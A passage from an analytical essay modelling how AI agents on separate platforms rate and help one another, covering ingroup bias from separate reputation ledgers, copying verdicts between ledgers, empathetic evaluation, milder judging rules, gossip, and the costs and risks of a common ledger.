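When groups keep separate ledgers and donors also habitually refuse outsiders, members as well as outsiders receive less help than under separate ledgers alone. If a donor refuses an outsider with a good entry, its own group's observer lists the donor as bad, which makes the donor less likely to receive help. This deterrent would disappear if observers came to see such refusals as normal and stopped condemning them. Favoritism would then also rest on a double standard, with observers condemning refusals to help members but not refusals to help outsiders.

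This may not happen often. Agents can copy only what they see, and many never see how others on their platform treat outsiders. Chen's histories gave no reason for the unequal treatment, but an agent that can see that each refused outsider had a bad entry may attribute the refusals to those entries. The ledgers also have to create a noticeable gap between members and outsiders. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the predicted figures were about 98% for members and 92% for outsiders, a gap that might be too small for agents to perceive as a norm. Missing records on today's registries could create a wider gap.

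The second inference is that trusting individual records over labels doesn't help if the records are skewed. In Chen's experiment, an agent judged the two candidates by what they had given it, so their records were accurate. But an agent that meets a stranger has only its group's ledger. If it ignores labels and follows that ledger, it is the discriminator in Nakamura and Masuda's model, where ρ reaches 0.49 under stern judging.

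Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that models would follow a skewed ledger. They labeled some participants as "safety-aligned" and others as "unaligned", or as having passed or not passed a safety audit, without giving the model any evidence for this. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it had such a credential and 6.2% of the time when it didn't. Credentials outweighed group loyalty, since models that lacked the credential didn't follow others that lacked it any more often than they followed unlabeled participants. A rating from a ledger is also a credential, and an agent that can't see how the rating came about has little reason to doubt it.

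Reducing the bias from labels could therefore increase the bias from separate ledgers. Suppose agents rely less on labels because they pay closer attention to records, which widens the gap between how often they help good and bad partners. Under stern judging, doubling that gap would roughly quadruple the bias from separate ledgers, as calculated earlier. An experimenter who swapped the agents' labels would find less favoritism, even as outsiders with undeserved bad entries received less help.

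## What would reduce the favoritism, and at what cost?

### Hiding where agents come from

The simplest remedy for label bias is to hide the labels. None of the unlabeled groups in the voting experiments split into factions, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what they need to know about each other's abilities. An orchestrator, the program that assigns work to the agents, would keep the record of which developer's model each agent runs on, so people could still route tasks, trace faults and hold someone accountable.

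Hiding labels does not reduce the favoritism that comes from separate ledgers, since the agents in Nakamura and Masuda's model never see labels. It is also hard to combine with a ledger. On the ERC-8004 registries, an agent's full identifier includes the number of its blockchain, as Xiong and colleagues explain, so an agent that looks up a partner's rating learns where the partner is registered. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to look up the rating and pass on nothing else. Even then, an agent could often infer from a missing rating that its partner is an outsider.

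Agents also lose some useful information. Two copies of one model may overlook the same bug, so an agent seeking a second opinion on its code has good reason to ask which model will check it. And if nobody keeps the labels, ρ can't be calculated, because that requires knowing which agents are outsiders.

### Copying verdicts between ledgers

Platforms A and B could instead share the reputations they record. Sharing only a log of events would not be enough, because both observers in the model already see every act. They judge the same donor differently because each looks up the recipient in its own ledger.

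A perfect log would prevent new mistakes, but under stern judging it would leave existing disagreements in place. To agree, the platforms must also share their verdicts, or start from identical ledgers and apply the same rule to the same events in the same order. (The order matters because the recipient's entry may change between the act and the moment B's observer reads about it.)

Nobody appears to have published a model of group ledgers that exchange verdicts, but the earlier calculation for two ledgers extends to this case. Each time an agent acts, suppose its own platform sends the new entry to the other platform with probability s, and the other platform adopts it. Otherwise both observers judge the act separately, as before. The chance x that the ledgers agree about an agent then settles where

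x = s + (1 − s)[x(1 − 2e) + e],

with e = 2μ(1 − μ) again the chance that exactly one observer slips. Solving for x gives

x = [s + (1 − s)e] / [s + 2e(1 − s)].

A copied entry is the same on both ledgers, so only the other entries contribute to the bias:

ρ = (1 − s)(1 − 2μ)(1 − x).

The table uses stern judging, μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6.

| Share of new entries copied (s) | Chance that the ledgers agree | ρ | Overall help |
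|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |

Copying one entry in ten recovers about three quarters of the help that separate ledgers lose. This small amount of copying has a large effect because, under stern judging, each mismatch otherwise leads to another from agent to agent almost indefinitely, and a single copied entry ends the chain. The bias falls by half once s reaches roughly four times the error rate. Under simple standing, chains are short even without copying, so copying one entry in ten only lowers the bias from 0.017 to 0.013.

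Under stern judging, more careful observers only delay the bias unless the platforms copy entries between their ledgers. If they copy one entry in a hundred, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% permanently lowers the bias from 0.39 to 0.14.

The platforms could also reconcile all their entries at intervals. If each platform replaced its away entries with the other's home entries after every ten actions per agent, they would copy as many entries as at s = 0.1. The bias would rise to about 0.16 before each reconciliation and average about 0.08, somewhat less than the 0.12 from copying entries one at a time.

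The drawback of copying entries is that each platform has to trust the other's verdicts. A defector that has bought a good entry on A may carry it to B, and fake ratings are cheap on today's registries. Partial copying limits the damage, because at s = 0.1 only one false entry in ten is copied. But the selection has to be independent of the platforms' interests, or A could send only praise for its own agents. The platforms also need to know which entries belong to the same agent, which the ERC-8004 registries can't yet confirm.

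### Judging donors by their own ledger

Observers can also stop a mismatch from spreading, without changing any existing entry, if they judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Radzvilavicius et al. (2019) studied this method, which they call empathetic evaluation, in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*.

In the earlier example of one wrong entry, A's ledger lists agent r as good and B's wrongly lists r as bad. When an agent on A helps r, B's observer now consults A's entry for r, sees that the agent had reason to consider r good, and approves. When an agent on B refuses r, A's observer consults B's entry, sees that the refusal was justified, and also approves. The ledgers still differ on r until r next acts, but their entries match for everyone who has dealt with r.

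If all observers always take the donor's view, the model predicts no ingroup bias, even under stern judging. Both ledgers list 99% of members and 99% of outsiders as good. Doing so occasionally helps nearly as much as copying does. The same kind of calculation gives a bias of 0.13 when the other platform's observer takes the donor's view in one case out of ten, and 0.02 when it does so in half of all cases.

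The published results concern agents with private lists rather than group ledgers. In simulations by Radzvilavicius et al., cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on how often observers took the donor's view. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when observers did this often, while image scoring produced the most when they never did. Taking the donor's view could also spread by imitation, but under stern judging it had to be fairly common already. Below that threshold, observers who took the donor's view less often earned more, and defectors eventually outcompeted discriminators.

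Empathetic evaluation excuses any refusal that the donor's ledger justifies. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, point out that a donor could therefore avoid both the cost of helping and the blame for refusing by pretending to think badly of every partner. A group ledger prevents individual agents from doing this, since anyone with access can check what the ledger recorded, but it doesn't prevent the platform from doing it.

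Suppose platform A lists all of B's agents as bad. A's agents then refuse every request from B's agents, and B's observer approves each refusal because A's ledger lists the refused agent as bad. B's agents therefore keep helping A's. With b = 3, c = 1 and 60% of dealings taking place within a platform, an agent on A earns 2.38 per round and an agent on B earns 0.79, compared with 1.98 each under honest ledgers.

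B could protect itself by checking what share of its agents A lists as bad. If everyone behaves equally well and all observers take the donor's view, that share should be about 1%, so a wholesale blacklist would stand out. A would have to publish its entries before its agents act on them. Otherwise, it could rewrite them afterward to justify a refusal. A might still claim that B's agents are worse, and B would need evidence from outside both ledgers to settle whether that is true.

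### Choosing a milder rule

Replacing stern judging with simple standing cuts the bias from 0.49 to 0.017 and doesn't require platforms to cooperate on records. But when b is large, unconditional helpers can spread among discriminators, which may later let in defectors.

That last step is uncertain. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, cite several studies in which simple standing and unconditional helpers coexist stably and keep defectors out. They add that nobody knows whether the mixture would survive a wider range of newcomers, including agents that help at random.

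A small dose of stern judging can keep the helpers out anyway. As before, let α be the probability that an observer applies stern judging rather than simple standing. A helper and a discriminator act differently only when their own ledger lists the recipient as bad, and when errors are rare and α is well below 1, the other ledger nearly always lists that recipient as good. The discriminator refuses and keeps its good home entry, but gets a bad entry on the other ledger. The helper pays c and earns a good entry on the other ledger, which is worth b(1 − θ) to it. With probability α it also gets a bad home entry, which costs it bθ. Helpers therefore spread only if

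b(1 − θ − αθ) > c.

Solving this for α, and then solving Nakamura and Masuda's equations for the bias, gives these values for two groups with θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.01:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | Least stern judging (α) needed to keep helpers out | Resulting ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.030 |
| Any | 0.67 | 0.070 |

At b = 3, observers need to condemn help to bad recipients only about one time in nine, which hardly increases the favoritism. Even a rate high enough to work at every benefit level produces a seventh of the bias of pure stern judging. This depends on agents dealing mostly with their own group, because if θ is below one half, helpers can spread at high enough benefits under any mixture of the two rules.

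A platform that softens its rule while others keep theirs may also be at a disadvantage, because stern-judging groups tend to receive more help from milder groups than they give. A milder rule is therefore easiest to adopt where platforms already use the same judge model or follow a common standard. The change may be small for platforms that let a language model judge conduct, since most of the models Pires and colleagues tested already approved of helping recipients with bad reputations.

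### Gossip and how much of it agents need

Agents that keep private lists can compare opinions before they act. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much of this comparison is needed for cooperation. In one version of the model, agents repeatedly adopt the opinions of randomly chosen peers. In the other, each agent consults a single common source about each of the other agents with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own opinion.

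Two agents are certain to share an opinion only if both consulted the source, which happens with probability Q², so consultation multiplies the chance of disagreement by 1 − Q². Peer gossip multiplies it by e^(−τ), where τ is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the population size. The two are equivalent when τ = −log(1 − Q²).

According to the formula, a common source requires much less communication than peer gossip. Under stern judging with b = 3, c = 1, 2% judgment errors and no failed deliveries, agents must consult the source at least 42% of the time to keep defectors out. With peer gossip, every agent in a population of 100 needs about 20 rounds of opinions about every other agent before each new round of assessments, and in a population of 1,000 it needs about 200.

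If agents consult the source just often enough to keep defectors out, they still disagree so often that donors grant only about 60% of requests. If agents consult it 80% of the time, donors grant 94%.

Murase and Hilbe reach the same threshold from a more general theory, which covers any way of bringing opinions into line. Suppose Charlie watches Alice decide whether to help Bob. If opinions are independent, Alice can't infer Charlie's view of Bob from her own, so she can't improve her standing with Charlie by helping only those she considers good. She does at least as well by always helping or never helping. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable in that case. For stability in the example above, if one agent considers somebody good, another must agree with probability above 0.67. They add that bringing opinions into line may be costly and becomes harder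 as groups grow.

Gossip has to cross between platforms to reduce favoritism. If agents gossip only with others on their own platform, they come to agree with each other but not with outsiders, which leaves the platforms with separate ledgers again. The gossip also has to be accurate. In a simulation that Stanford University (2024) describes, cooperation thrived only when the gossipers had accurate information.

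### Who would set up and pay for a common ledger?

A common ledger removes the disagreement. Radzvilavicius and colleagues model it as a public institution, a panel of judges that publishes one verdict on each agent. A strict panel lists an agent as good only if all the judges approve, while a tolerant panel requires only one approval. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under stern judging and simple standing, and tolerant panels did best under image scoring and shunning. The best panel always had more than one judge, though two were usually enough.

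Once nearly all agents relied on the institution, those that trusted their own judgment did worse, because they refused partners whom everyone else considered good. The institution's early spread is harder to justify morally. Under stern judging, a strict panel at first lists most agents as bad, so its first followers refuse most requests. They prosper because agents that still judge privately help them half the time.

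Under stern judging, a platform whose agents already use a group ledger has to switch to a common ledger all at once. A new common ledger would agree with A's ledger about only half of all agents, so an agent on A that switched alone would get a bad entry on A's ledger about half the time. Until B also joins, the common ledger works just as A's own ledger did. When B joins, half of its agents start with a bad entry, but each gets a new verdict the next time it acts, and about 99% of those verdicts will be good. The bad start would last much longer on ledgers that average years of ratings.

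Somebody also has to pay the judges. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* calculates the highest tax that rational agents would accept, which is the difference between their earnings with and without the institution. The paper assumes that without it, private opinions destroy cooperation and everyone earns nothing. With b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors, agents would pay up to 1.98 per round, which is everything they gain from cooperating.

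Platforms that already have working ledgers would gain much less from a common one. Separate ledgers under stern judging yield 1.59 per round at θ = 0.6, so a common ledger would add at most 0.39. It would add about 0.01 under simple standing, and about 0.05 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on both platforms. Platforms that use mild rules would therefore have little reason to fund a common ledger, though they also have little favoritism to remove.

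The institution can discourage tax evasion by auditing agents and listing evaders as bad. Discriminators that evade the tax can't spread if the chance of an audit exceeds the tax as a share of the most that agents would be willing to pay. If the tax is 20% of that maximum, the institution has to audit more than one agent in five each round. But a bad entry would then no longer mean that an agent had treated others badly. An honest agent whose owner hadn't paid would look like a defector, which would replace the gap between platforms with a gap between payers and nonpayers.

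### The risks of relying on one ledger

With a common ledger, a successful attack or bribe misleads every agent at once. The taxation paper finds that regular audits of the judges can stop agents that buy good entries from spreading, but someone has to carry out those audits. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that institutions meant to support cooperation themselves depend on people's willingness to take part and resist corruption. If A runs the common ledger, B has to trust A not to judge A's agents more kindly than B's.

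Using one ledger also makes honest errors worse for the agents they affect. With a 1% error rate, one honest agent in a hundred can't get help anywhere at any given time. With two separate ledgers under simple standing, an agent is shut out only if both list it as bad, which happens to about one in 4,000. Donors refuse slightly more requests overall with separate ledgers, but the refusals are spread over more agents. *Gossip Agents* raises the related concern that exchanging opinions may lead a whole population to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

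In the donation game, an agent that everyone refuses to help can still help somebody and earn a new entry. A seller can't, because it gets rated only when someone hires it. If all buyers consult the same ledger and avoid badly rated sellers, one mistaken entry could put an honest seller out of business permanently. A common ledger for markets would need either a way to appeal or a way for badly rated agents to prove themselves on small jobs.

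More judges can reduce wrongful exclusions, depending on how the panel combines their votes. Suppose all the judges see the same act and each errs independently 1% of the time. A majority of three would wrongly condemn about 0.03% of honest agents. A strict panel of two, which works well under stern judging, condemns an agent if either judge does. It would wrongly condemn about 2%, twice as many as a single judge. If the judges run on the same language model and share 80% of their errors, a majority of three would still wrongly condemn about 0.8%.

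Two platforms can get most of the benefit of a single ledger while keeping their own. If they copy half of all new entries, the bias falls to 0.01, and the ledgers disagree about only 2% of agents. A person or a third judge could review those disagreements, which a single ledger would never reveal. In markets where one wrong entry can end an agent's business, keeping the second record is probably more valuable than removing the remaining 0.01 of bias.
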